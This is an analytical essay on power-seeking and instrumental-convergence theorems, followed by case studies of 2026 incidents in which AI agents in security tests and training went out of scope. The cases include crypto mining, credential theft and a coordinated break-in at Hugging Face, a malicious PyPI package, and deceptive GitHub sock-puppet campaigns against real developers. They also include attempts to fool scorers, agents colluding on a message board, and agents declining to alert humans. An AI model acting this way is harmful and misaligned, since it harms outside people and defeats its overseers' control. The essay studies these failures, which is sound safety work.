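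The application to shutdown attracted the most attention. An agent that has been switched off can only stay off. Turner and colleagues prove that, for most reward functions, an agent maximising its long-run average reward does better to avoid being switched off. In Pac-Man, for instance, being caught by a ghost leads to a single "game over" state, whereas staying alive leaves thousands of possibilities open. Staying alive is therefore better under most reward functions, even though most of them look nothing like the game's real score.

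Keeping options open can also make an agent more careful. Turner and colleagues suggest that an optimal agent crossing a room will tend not to break a vase right away, because breaking it would rule out every future in which the vase is whole.

### What the theorem assumes about goals

The worked case assumes that outcome values are independent and come from the same distribution. The general theorem doesn't need this assumption and holds for any reward function, because it compares that function with its own rearrangements. The result is a count of rearrangements, so to predict what an agent will do, one must also assume that they are about equally likely to end up as its goal. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that they aren't, since designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but respond that it may be hard to find one that doesn't reward harmful power-seeking.

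The result depends heavily on this, as a small change to the example shows. Suppose training makes A, the outcome the designers intended, much more attractive, so that its value is the best of nine draws instead of one. The right-hand move then leads to the best of the twelve draws only three times in twelve, so the agent goes left with probability 3/4.

Costs matter as well. If values are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and going right costs $c$, the chance that going right is still better is

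$$\tfrac{3}{4} - c + \tfrac{c^4}{4}.$$

At $c = 0.25$ this is almost exactly one half, so the tendency disappears once the extra options carry a penalty equal to a quarter of the difference between the worst possible outcome and the best.

The theorem also covers only agents that act optimally and can see the whole state of their environment. It doesn't show that these agents will accumulate resources at other people's expense. Turner and colleagues only conjecture this, and Thorstad is right that they give little argument for it.

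### Trained agents are not random draws

Thorstad mainly objects to judging how likely an agent's values are by counting the ways they could be rearranged. In his example, he can help an old lady cross the street, which he values at 1, or rob her, which he values at −100. Swapping the two numbers would give him a robber's values. Adding blackmail and murder to the options creates many more rearrangements that favour crime, but it doesn't make him any more likely to have become a criminal, because his values came from his upbringing and not from a random choice among rearrangements.

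He also shows that the count depends on how the modeller divides up the world. Suppose engineers replace the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless internal states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going in. Thorstad is inclined to conclude that a sophisticated agent would treat all those states as much the same, so the number of states was never a good guide to its behaviour. That seems more reasonable than concluding that engineers can remove the danger just by building a Dreamland. The worked example has the same weakness. If the agent doesn't care about the differences between B, C and D, there is effectively only one outcome on the right, and the probability of going there drops from 3/4 to 1/2.

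Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, try to defend a narrower version of the argument that applies only to goals that training does not rule out. Their example is CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always at the end of the level during training. The goals "reach the coin" and "reach the end" both fit that training perfectly. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

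Rearranging the rewards of states that the agent never visited in training does not change how it behaved during training, so the swapping argument still works for those states. Suppose the agent meets a new situation in which it can shut down or go on to any of $n$ states that it can keep revisiting. Krakovna and Kramar prove that at least $n/(n+1)$ of the goals compatible with training then favour avoiding shutdown. With three such states, the minimum is again 3/4.

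The result depends on several assumptions. The agent must have learned a goal, and that goal must be a random pick from those compatible with training. Rewards can't be negative, the numbers of states and actions must be finite, and the agent must give a lot of weight to the future. No situation from training can be reachable from the new one. The random pick and the complete break with training are the hardest to accept for an agent built on a language model. Such a model has read about offices, passwords and other people's property in countless settings, and what it learned in one setting tends to affect what it does in the next. The values of new states therefore depend partly on the values of old ones. But it's unclear how far good behaviour carries over, so the result remains a reason not to infer safety from training performance alone.

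Another gap is that real agents are never optimal. Turner and Tadepalli show that the tendency appears in many kinds of decision-making, from optimal to partly random, as long as the procedure is retargetable. A procedure is retargetable if changing its target can redirect its choices. This extends the theorem to more kinds of agents, but it doesn't show which targets training produces.

Training could also make power-seeking more likely than a random draw would. According to *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), a system with far-reaching goals that its developers would reject might behave well as long as it expected them to penalise bad behaviour. The good behaviour would earn high rewards, so training would strengthen the goals that led to it. This requires a system that already has such goals and can tell when it is being supervised.

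*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) takes seriously the possibility that developers who try to train systems not to seek power in unintended ways won't find it that hard. It still expects that systems that plan strategically towards problematic objectives will have incentives to seek power by default.

Thorstad's own evidence on this point is weak. He asked GPT-4o, now an old model, whether it would infect everyone with tumours in order to cure cancer faster, and it refused for sensible reasons. This supports his claim that language models don't treat an instruction as a bare formula to maximise. But we can infer little from a chat answer about what an agent with tools will do when the approved method has failed and an unapproved one is available.

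### Which choices the thesis can predict

Gallow grants the assumption that goals are random but argues that little follows from it. He proves that in any single choice between two options, random desires are as likely to favour one as the other. The figure in the worked example is 3/4 because the agent gets a second choice, among B, C and D, after going right. If a lottery chose among them instead, the agent would go right only half the time.

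He does find three biases. An agent with random desires is somewhat more likely to choose options that leave less to chance and options that give it more choices later. In some decisions, it is also somewhat more likely to keep its desires as they are. But none of these biases amounts to seeking resources, or even to staying alive. For example, suppose the agent can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, after which it gets the same choice again if it survives. More possible plans begin with pulling the trigger, so all else being equal the agent will probably pull it. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes the bias towards keeping desires, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

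Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends more of the original thesis. He defines power as the range of lotteries an agent can bring about, where a lottery assigns a probability to each outcome. If one option makes available every lottery that another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the first. If the first option widens the range in every direction, almost any agent with preferences will choose it and will accept at least a small risk to get it. Survival roughly fits this pattern, because an agent that is still running can usually choose to do nothing. Free information does too, because an agent can always ignore it.

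Most real choices involve trade-offs, and the better option then depends on the agent's goal. For example, an agent might face four possible outcomes and have two options. The first lets it rule out any one outcome and gives the other three a chance of 1/3 each. The second lets it raise any one outcome's chance to 1/2 and leaves the others at 1/6 each. An agent that gives one outcome a value of 0 and the rest a value of 1 prefers the first option, which has an expected value of 1 instead of 5/6. An agent that values only one outcome prefers the second, which gives that outcome a chance of 1/2 instead of 1/3. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of options by power can predict the choices of agents whose goals are unknown.

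He concludes that the thesis predicts behaviour best when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, and may predict little in a world with many powerful actors. He doesn't discuss computer permissions, but they are unusually close to the first case. An administrator can usually do everything an ordinary user can and more, and obtaining a password rarely takes away anything the agent could do before. Administrator rights are also close to absolute power within one machine. One would therefore expect agents to converge on seeking access before they converge on seeking money or hardware, especially where gaining access takes only a few commands and the agent sees little risk of being stopped. This fits the agent that used its browser's excess rights to change the time on a post, and the agents that gathered credentials in July 2026.

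The prediction still depends on what the agent values. Tarsney notes that an agent might be averse to seeking power as such, and no theorem about the usefulness of power rules that out. If a developer can train in a strong enough reluctance to use other people's passwords, the agent's own preferences will count against gaining access that way.

### ROME and the cryptocurrency mining

Researchers at Alibaba came across an apparent example of resource-seeking while training ROME, an open-source agent for software work. They were using reinforcement learning, the kind of training by trial and reward that also produced the rewritten post. *Let It Flow* (2025), their own report, says the company's cloud firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers early one morning, including attempts to reach internal systems and traffic typical of cryptocurrency mining.

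The team first suspected a misconfiguration or an intruder. When the alerts continued, they compared the firewall's timestamps with their training records and found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The logs showed that the agent had started the activity itself. It had mined cryptocurrency on graphics processors meant for training and, in one instance, opened a remote-access channel to an outside address.

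An agent with a software task had taken computing power and outside access, both of which appear in most accounts of convergent goals. The developers call the behaviour "instrumental side effects" of autonomous tool use. The mining was clearly a side effect, meaning a change to the world that the task did not require and the user did not authorise. The word "instrumental" is harder to justify, because it implies that the mining helped with something. The developers report that the task prompts did not ask for these actions and that the tasks did not require them.

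Mining could have served a task only if the agent could spend the proceeds on that task. The developers' account mentions no purchase, wallet or other use for the coins. Mining also ties up processors, which are useful for almost any computing task. So the mining doesn't count as an unanticipated method, because such a method has to serve the assigned goal.

Several other explanations fit the published facts at least as well. Models are trained on a great deal of text about hacked servers, which criminals often use for mining, so the agent may have reproduced a familiar sequence of commands while trying things out. The scoring may also have contributed. *Let It Flow* warns elsewhere that faulty tests can reward flawed attempts, and a scorer that checked only the finished software would have given full marks to an attempt that also mined coins. Training would then have strengthened the mining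 along with the useful steps.

A weaker form of convergence is also possible. If taking extra resources had helped on many earlier tasks, the agent might have formed a general habit of taking them, even on tasks where they were useless. One could test this by comparing scores on the same tasks with and without mining, checking whether mining became more common during training, and looking for any link between the coins and the task in the agent's written reasoning. The developers publish none of these comparisons. They do report that the violations recurred intermittently across several runs with no clear pattern over time, whereas one would expect violations to become more frequent if training had steadily strengthened the habit.

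## What agents did to outside systems in the 2026 security tests

ROME's developers never established what the mining was for. Investigators know much more about the agents' aims in three sets of incidents that came to light in July and August 2026, because they could read what the agents wrote while working. In each set, agents doing security exercises attacked real companies or people outside the test. All three organisations that ran the tests report that the agents were trying to complete their assigned exercise, so these cases fit the definition of an unanticipated method better than the mining does.

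### OpenAI's test and the agents' message board

In early July, OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 capture-the-flag tasks. Each task identifies a flaw in a piece of software, which the agent must use to break in and retrieve the flag. The instructions prohibited any other method and warned agents that using one would count as failure. According to METR, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents from 7 July, each in its own sandbox, and gave some of them enough budget to run for days. It had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous security work so that it could measure the models' full capabilities. About 95% of the agents involved in the later attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

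The sandboxes had no direct internet access, but agents could install software from the internal package store that other agents had used as a message board in May. OpenAI reports that agents gained administrator rights over the store in late June and that their traffic caused an outage on 4 July. Staff rebuilt the store, which erased the old messages, and the security tests resumed on 7 July. Within about a day, agents found a new route through the store to the public internet and a new way to leave each other notes.

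The busiest board started late on 8 July. An agent that called itself PHASEONE10841, after its task, had concluded that the flaw it was supposed to use could never reveal the flag. It noticed traces of other agents in the package store and posted a request for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. The agents that looked for help in the store usually had tasks that, like PHASEONE10841's, could not be solved by the intended route.

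The agents soon began to divide up the work. About ten hours after the board started, an agent arrived with the same task as PHASEONE10841 and a much larger budget. PHASEONE10841 sent it a file of notes, and the new agent became a coordinator, giving other agents hundreds of assignments. METR estimates that the coordinator sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, 9 had received work from it, directly or through other agents.

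Agents could ask others to leave a shared resource alone, and they could veto each other's plans. This system worked unevenly. In one case, a team waited for an absent member responsible for a shared file, announced a countdown and replaced the file only when nobody objected. In another, an agent proposed a riskier step, allowed about 40 seconds for a veto and went ahead when none came. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, several agents started signing their messages cryptographically. METR believes the agents used the board to achieve things no single agent of similar ability could have, but finds it hard to say how much of the coordination helped them and how much distracted them.

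### A check that did not exist

Within an hour of the first message, an agent posted that it could work out the flags from published information, without breaking into anything. Another agent later confirmed this against a real flag. From then on, agents on the board could get an answer that would have passed, whatever their task.

The agents held back from submitting the flags they already had because they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym. They concluded from it that the scorer would compare the flag with the correct one and would also have a model read the record of the run to check that the agent had used the intended flaw. METR's understanding is that OpenAI never implemented the second check, so an agent could have earned full marks by submitting the flag it already had. The agents believed in the check only in the sense that they wrote about it in their reasoning and acted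 on it, often to their considerable disadvantage. This belief was sensible because their instructions also included a warning that they would fail for taking other routes.

Agents described themselves as "poisoned" once they had seen the flag, because they thought the scorer would detect where it first appeared in their record. Some warned new agents not to look at it. The coordinator assigned hundreds of agents to make a flag look honestly won, for example by having the real target swapped for an easier one or by interfering with the scorer. Some agents also tried to alter the records of their own actions. METR saw no sign that the agents had found a general way past the scorer by 13 July.

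Much of this research depended on agents willing to ruin their own attempts. The coordinator appointed recruiters, who looked for agents near the end of their budgets and pressed them to run dangerous experiments to benefit the others. One volunteer never reported back, and the rest warned everybody not to repeat its experiment. Another agent still had a very large budget and hesitated to end its run early. After others urged it on, it reasoned: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." This reasoning doesn't fit well with the idea that each agent was simply maximising its own score, because the results would arrive after its run had ended. But an agent that believed it was poisoned had less to lose than it might seem.

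The agents' behaviour resembles the "nearest unblocked strategy" described on Arbital. They had a simple way to cheat, thought a rule blocked it and looked for a way round the rule. Unusually, there was no such rule, and the agents had only inferred it from a paper. If they had known how the scorer worked, many would probably have submitted their flags on 8 or 9 July, which would have ended their runs. OpenAI would then have had inflated test results, but the agents would have had much less reason to break into Hugging Face.

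### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI reports that agents were already trying to fetch task-related material from Hugging Face on 8 July, and that later that day some asked on the message board for public material from the site. METR traces the search for logins to 9 July, when PHASEONE10841 found a restricted dataset on Hugging Face. The dataset held records of another AI model's attempts at CyberGym, a benchmark that shares many tasks with ExploitGym. The agent asked on the board whether anyone had a login. The next morning another agent, 38148c, found working credentials that users had left exposed on the internet and posted them for everyone. METR counted two credentials, while OpenAI counted 14.

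For the rest of 10 July, the agents used fairly ordinary methods, apart from the stolen logins. They tried to open accounts and asked for access to private datasets, and a few of them got it. Early on 11 July, 38148c made a Hugging Face server return files that should have stayed private. Shortly after 16:00 UTC, another agent ran its own commands on one of the company's servers. OpenAI calculates that the agents gained administrator-level access across several clusters (groups of linked servers) less than 13 hours later.

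Agents joined almost as quickly. About 20% of those on the board were taking part when 38148c obtained the first files, and over 90% were by that afternoon, although some may have helped only briefly. About 700 agents took part in all. Roughly 60% of the board's traffic that afternoon was about the attack.

At around 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at the same moment, including all the main coordinators METR had identified. METR doesn't know why, but thinks some outside process probably ended their runs. If so, the attack was greatly weakened by accident. The remaining agents kept collecting credentials and copied the company's source code early on 13 July. Hugging Face shut them out later that day.

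According to OpenAI, agents ran code on 41 of the servers that process datasets for Hugging Face's site. They collected credentials for Hugging Face's cloud services, private network and internal messaging system, and they downloaded four private code repositories. They took a 731 MB private file from one user's account and copied some private data to public parts of the site. They also drafted a change to Hugging Face's private source code, but it never took effect.

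Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before it knew whose agents had attacked it. It reported that the agents had gained access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials. It found no evidence of tampering with the public models, datasets or applications on its site, and it found its published software clean. Its log of the attack contained more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face was then still checking whether the agents had reached customers' or partners' data. OpenAI's later list suggests that they had, since it includes the file from a user's account.

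The agents also used other outside systems. They took control of a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing company, and attacked Hugging Face from there. Modal has confirmed that its own platform remained secure. The agents also used a login they had found online to store files and stolen credentials in someone's account at a service that OpenAI does not name. OpenAI has found no evidence of harm to that service beyond the use of the account.

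OpenAI was slow to learn of its own part in this. On 17 July, after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. Two days later, an alert led OpenAI's staff to agents that were by then breaking into its research systems. On 20 July, investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the files those agents had stored, and the two companies realised they were probably investigating the same incident.

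### What the agents were looking for

The two investigations differ on why the agents wanted to get into Hugging Face. OpenAI reports that they were trying to cheat by finding or stealing answers to their tasks. METR, which worked with a researcher from the AI safety group Redwood Research, concludes that they mainly wanted to know how the scorer worked. The agents hoped that the scorer's code, or records of other agents' attempts, would show them how to get past a check they believed existed.

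METR's main evidence is an analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An AI model read what each agent had written and labelled every reason it found, so most agents have several labels.

| Reason in the agent's written reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or getting access to it | 97 |
| Finding a solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Getting shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
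| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| Carrying out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Getting the target software reset | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The second row somewhat supports OpenAI's version. When the model had to choose one main reason for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60 agents and solutions or records for about 30. METR cautions that these two reasons were often hard to tell apart, because an agent might seek another agent's records to learn about the scorer. It also cautions that nobody had time to check the labels closely.

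METR's account still fits the agents' situation better. They could already work out their flags, and many were confident that their task had no legitimate solution, so a stolen answer would have helped them little. OpenAI itself reports that agents tried to convince the scorer that they had not cheated. If the agents wanted answers, keeping answers out of reach would have removed their reason to attack. If METR is right, telling them how the scorer worked would have done more to keep them away from Hugging Face, but it would also have made cheating easier.

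The third row fits the argument that agents will converge on seeking access. Two-thirds of the agents expressed a general interest in infrastructure or credentials, often without a clear idea of what they would do with them. The agent that first ran commands on a Hugging Face server hoped to find records of earlier attempts at its task, adding, "Even if all failed, logs could have novel exploration." Other agents thought Hugging Face might be hosting part of the test itself. METR could not find out whether they had good reason to think so, and the agents that looked into it found nothing.

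### Joining an attack they recognised as out of scope

METR found that the agents often acknowledged they were doing something unintended, and it found no agent that had concluded the attack was part of its task. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra."

Some agents briefly justified going ahead. One noted that attacking outside infrastructure was beyond the intended scope, then continued: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Both reasons probably contributed to such decisions. The approved route was closed, and by the morning of 11 July an agent new to the board would find hundreds of others already at work.

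Many agents also tried to help the others, whom they called their peers or the collective. They shared discoveries that did not help with their own tasks, and METR saw no agent trying to benefit from the board without contributing. An agent that found the board would often pick an existing team and start work without considering whether this would help it pass. A quarter of the 100 agents in METR's analysis joined at least partly because another agent assigned them work, and METR thinks agents may have treated such assignments as instructions.

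Agents also used the board to restrain one another. One agent found that it could send email from a system the others had taken over, and it considered writing to a researcher to ask for access to a private dataset. It worried that this would be social engineering, meaning the manipulation of people to get into a system, so it asked the board for consent. An agent using the name 38148c, which had found the stolen logins and extracted the first files from Hugging Face, vetoed the idea, and the first agent dropped it. These agents could therefore refuse a method on ethical grounds, but they objected to the email and not to the break-in they were carrying out.

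Other refusals were rare. One agent found a credential that would have let it restart or delete Hugging Face's servers. It decided not to do either, but kept using other stolen credentials. Another agent recognised the uploads to Hugging Face as malicious and took no part in them. METR concludes that ethical concerns seldom changed what agents did.

No agent warned a human. METR searched all of its records for agents that had considered doing so and found between three and six. Some reasoned that reporting was not their task. Others saw no obvious way to reach anybody and did not look for one. One agent found a private key in some logs and called for urgent containment, but it posted the call on the message board.

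### What METR could not examine

METR's report is the only outside investigation of these events. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, which limited their investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July. The agreement excluded the message boards in May, the attack on OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, and the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and response. It also excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances. The researchers could not query the main model because OpenAI had blocked access to it after the incident.

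OpenAI gave METR about 1,300 records of individual runs, which METR estimates cover a little over 90% of the activity on the board. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report, and it limited verbatim quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. METR says that, except where noted in the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. METR also says it worries that a harsh report might discourage companies from letting investigators in. It says this worry influenced how it handled drafting and redactions, but it stands by its findings.

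The weakest point is that the researchers gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had also taken part in the attack. They did this because many of the records ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The model tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about, and in one case it failed to make clear that an agent had behaved maliciously and deceptively. METR noticed no deliberate lies but can't rule them out.

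The number of messages and the finding that agents held a false belief about the scorer are fairly reliable, because the messages themselves support them. The figures on motive depend almost entirely on GPT-5.6 Sol's judgment. The finding that agents knew they were out of scope comes from a search of only 10 to 30 runs, although the agents' own words are hard to interpret any other way. METR suspects its analysis may make the agents' reasoning look more innocent, and their teamwork more impressive, than they really were.

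### Claude's break-ins at three companies

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the attack, which prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that Claude broke into a real organisation's systems in six of the 141,006 runs in which it could have reached the internet, or about one in 23,500. Four of the six were attempts at the same task, so Anthropic counts three incidents. The earliest dated from April. The count excludes any runs in which Claude attacked a real system but failed to break in.

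The tasks were capture-the-flag exercises in environments provided by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks. The prompts described Claude's surroundings as a simulation with no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the machines were connected to the internet, so Claude did not have to break through any barrier to reach outside systems. The prompts set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag. Security exercises often include realistic details, so a target's realistic appearance was not, on its own, a clear sign that it was real.

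In the first incident, Irregular had invented a target company whose name matched a real website's address. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the invented company, found the real one online and broke in. It took credentials and got access to a database containing several hundred rows of live data, which Anthropic considers the most serious damage of the three incidents. Claude's reasoning shows that it eventually recognised the system as real each time, but it carried on. In two of the runs, it decided the real company must be part of the exercise.

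In the second incident, Claude Mythos 5 found a document in the test environment that told new developers at an invented company to install a software package that did not exist. Claude decided to publish a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, so that the invented company would install it. It needed a PyPI account, which required an email address, which required a phone number. Claude looked for a free number, then tried several ways to get money to buy one, but all of these attempts failed. It eventually found an email provider that would accept it, opened the PyPI account and published the package.

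Money was an instrumental goal because it would have bought the phone number, which led through several further steps to the flag. Claude stopped trying to get money as soon as it found another way to get the email address.

The package was online for about an hour before PyPI's automatic defences removed it, and in that time 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One of them belonged to a security company that routinely installs new packages to check them for malware. The package sent the company's credentials back to Claude, which used them to get further into its systems. Claude had not known that the company existed when it published the package.

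Early in this run, Claude had reasoned that publishing the package would be a real attack if the internet were real, and that this would be "NOT okay". It then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation, partly because the systems showed the year as 2026, which it took as proof that they were staged. When automated scanners began installing the package, Claude assumed they were part of the exercise too.

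In the third incident, an unreleased research model could not reach its intended target and looked for others online. It scanned about 9,000 of them and broke into one company's web application using well-known methods. It later found that the system belonged to a cloud account unconnected to the exercise, concluded that the target was real, and stopped.

Nobody seems to have noticed these break-ins at the time. Anthropic and Irregular discovered them in the review, and the two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not detected them. Anthropic withheld the runs to protect the organisations involved, except for one lightly edited record of the package incident, which it promised to release. Its account of what Claude believed therefore rests mainly on its own reading of the runs.

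### Invented people on GitHub

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, had a similar problem in the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve exercises on simulated computer networks. Between 25 and 28 July, agents in 10 of these runs took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5, which AISI used in 43 runs, took 17 of the actions. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. AISI counted failed attempts as well as successful ones, so its figures are not directly comparable with Anthropic's.

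AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a capable human attacker. It had switched off the developers' security filters for the same reason. No agent escaped its sandbox, and AISI found none that had tried. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone or to avoid deceiving people. In some runs, a badly written prompt had also led the agent to conclude that the exercise could not be solved within its scope.

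Most of the 19 actions were part of a single Mythos 5 agent's sustained attempt to get malicious code into an open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share software and propose changes to each other's work. The agent researched the project's maintainers, the people who decide which changes to accept, and created several false identities. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* describes how the agent hid the malicious code in what looked like an ordinary bug fix. The agent then used a second account to pose as an independent reviewer and vouch for the fix, and emailed the developers, pressing them to approve it.

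Another GitHub user recognized that the fix contained malicious code and warned the maintainer. The security news site SC Media identifies the user as Sinan Can Demir, aged 24, and the project as myNetwork. The agent denied wrongdoing. It replaced the malicious code with a new version, publicly claimed to have corrected an accident, and used a second account to discredit Demir. AISI adds that the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. The maintainer rejected the change.

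To reach its targets, the agent also sent real people messages and files designed to get them, or their AI programming tools, to run harmful code. It hid instructions where it expected other AI systems to read and follow them. Separately, one agent posted public messages on GitHub offering to work with others on the same exercise and explaining how to reuse the accounts it had set up. Later agents found and used the accounts. These agents could find each other through a public website, whereas OpenAI's agents had needed a shared package store.

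AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test machine on the morning of 28 July. Staff looked at what the agent was doing, found the proposed change on GitHub and ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI then worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users they had approached.

AISI has found no resulting real-world harm. An agent came closest to succeeding when a GitHub user who was suspicious of the code tested it in an isolated environment. According to Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script*, the agent briefly had full control inside that environment and watched for GitHub credentials, but recovered none.

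AISI is certain that the agent was trying to solve the exercise, but less sure whether it understood that its actions affected real people. The technical report, which Willison (2026) quotes on his blog, describes the targets as "what were, in practice, real people and organisations", which leaves open whether the agent knew they were real. The evidence so far is mixed. In parts of its written reasoning, the agent considers whether its surroundings are real.

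## How training, impossible tasks and persistence lead agents off the intended route

To find out why its agents had attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI used AI monitors to search the records of millions of earlier runs. It found that agents in training had already gone beyond their tasks in similar ways and had earned reward for it. It also found that impossible tasks and very long runs made this more likely in July.

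### How reward strengthens an accident

In reinforcement learning, a developer lets a model attempt tasks, scores the attempts, and adjusts the model so that whatever it did in the high-scoring ones becomes more likely. Methods differ in detail. A widely used one, group relative policy optimisation, has the model attempt the same task several times and compares each attempt with the others:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma}$$

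Here $r_i$ is the score of attempt $i$, and $\bar r$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores. Training makes the steps in attempt $i$ more likely if $A_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a broken task that no honest attempt can pass. If all eight fail, they score the same and the model learns nothing. But if one attempt happens to find a way to satisfy the scorer, it scores 1 and gets an $A_i$ of about 2.6, while the other seven get about −0.4. An attempt that correctly reported the fault would be among those seven, so training would make such reports slightly rarer. On a sound task that half the attempts solve, each success gets an $A_i$ of only 1, so training reinforces it less than the rare cheat on the broken task.

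Training involves so many attempts that even unlikely accidents happen repeatedly. An agent that finds a loophole once in 10,000 attempts will find one about 100 times in a million, and each rewarded find makes the next more likely. The next may be a different loophole, because training adjusts a single model that handles every task, so it can also strengthen the general steps that led to the first one, such as searching for hidden files or checking what a tool has permission to do.

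In one case from OpenAI's review, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original program. It could send inputs to the original and check whether its own version gave the same outputs. The agent found a flaw in this testing interface that let it access the original, copied the program exactly into its submission and received a high reward. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes the agent's reasoning just beforehand: "We exfiltrated package, but allowed? We just need solve. Fine." The agent had noticed a possible problem and dismissed it by appealing to the goal. If the reward applied to everything the model wrote during the attempt, as it usually does, training reinforced this dismissal as well as the copying.

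OpenAI also tracked what it calls out-of-bounds probing, which includes looking for hidden evaluation code, inspecting network settings and testing the limits of tools. It did this over part of a training run that contributed to the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. Probing became more frequent over that period, whereas ROME's developers had seen no clear trend in their agent's violations. Unauthorised messages between agents stayed about as common, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data, rose sharply. OpenAI trains its models to cooperate through an official tool, and it believes they carried the habit over to tasks meant for a single agent.

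The rate may have risen because reward was strengthening the habit, but it could also have risen because the model was presumably becoming more capable during the run. A more capable agent finds more openings even if it looks no harder for them. Repeating the run without the faulty tasks would separate the two explanations. OpenAI says only that the reinforcement "may have contributed" to what the model did in the security tests.

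The timing adds some support, since the research model trained while agents were using the first message board, and its agents were quick to build a new one in July. But one company's training run can't be the whole explanation, because Anthropic's models also attacked outsiders in July, and they had had no contact with OpenAI's package store.

### Whether the habit spreads to other behaviour

Training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can produce bad behaviour in unrelated situations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, published in November 2025 by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, reported this in models trained by reinforcement learning in coding environments where cheating was possible. The models that learned to cheat went on to reason about harmful goals, cooperate with malicious actors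 and sabotage safety research.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the result with Llama-3.3-70B, an openly available and fairly old model. They trained it on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests and gave it hints about how to cheat. By the end of training, the models that had learned to cheat did so on nearly every problem. The researchers then put the models in situations unrelated to coding. In one, a trading assistant could fabricate a rule violation by a human colleague, which would lead the firm to expand the assistant's role. In another, the model could use blackmail to stop the company from installing a system to monitor it. Misaligned behaviour rose as cheating became more common, and did not rise in runs where the model never learned to cheat.

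A small change to the training prompt, called inoculation prompting, mostly prevented the spread. Models told that passing the tests was the only goal, and that reward hacking counted as aligned behaviour in this case, still cheated, but they scored about as well on the other evaluations as models that had never learned to cheat. This result suggests that the damage comes less from cheating itself than from learning to cheat when cheating is wrong.

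The result has limits. Every problem in the experiment rewarded cheating and the prompt explained how to do it, so the model had far more exposure to cheating than it would if only some of its tasks were faulty. Golechha and colleagues tried inoculation on other models and found no measurable benefit. Jose and Stastny also tried giving permission in advance, by training the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model agreed with the documents when asked, but it then learned to cheat faster and ended up more misaligned than it did without them.

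An agent that has learned to look for openings in the sandbox of a social media task can do the same in the sandbox of a security test, without any other change in its behaviour. This is enough to explain the July attack without emergent misalignment, which matters more when considering what else such a model might do.

### Tasks with no honest solution

In many of the known cases, the agent started looking for another method after the intended one failed. In an early and much-discussed example from 2024, OpenAI was testing o1-preview, one of its first reasoning models, on a capture-the-flag task when a fault in the test set-up stopped the target machine from starting. The model searched the network for the target, found that it could send commands to the system hosting the test, and used that system to start a new copy of the target in a way that revealed the flag. In the o1 system card,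 its published account of the models' safety testing, OpenAI called this benign troubleshooting but also noted that the model had gained extra access once its goal proved impossible.

The message board in OpenAI's package store began in a similar way. On 8 May 2026, an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, but it had no internet access and could not reach them. OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible. The agent tried to get online through the package store, failed, and happened to leave a file there. Four days later, another agent was missing a protein database file. It reasoned that some other agent might have the file and left a note in the store asking for it. The next day, agents exploring the store began to find such notes.

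The security tests in July contained many more tasks of this kind. METR counts an ExploitGym task as impossible if nobody could break into the target using the assigned flaw. ExploitGym was not meant to include such tasks, but it can be hard to tell whether a flaw is usable. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

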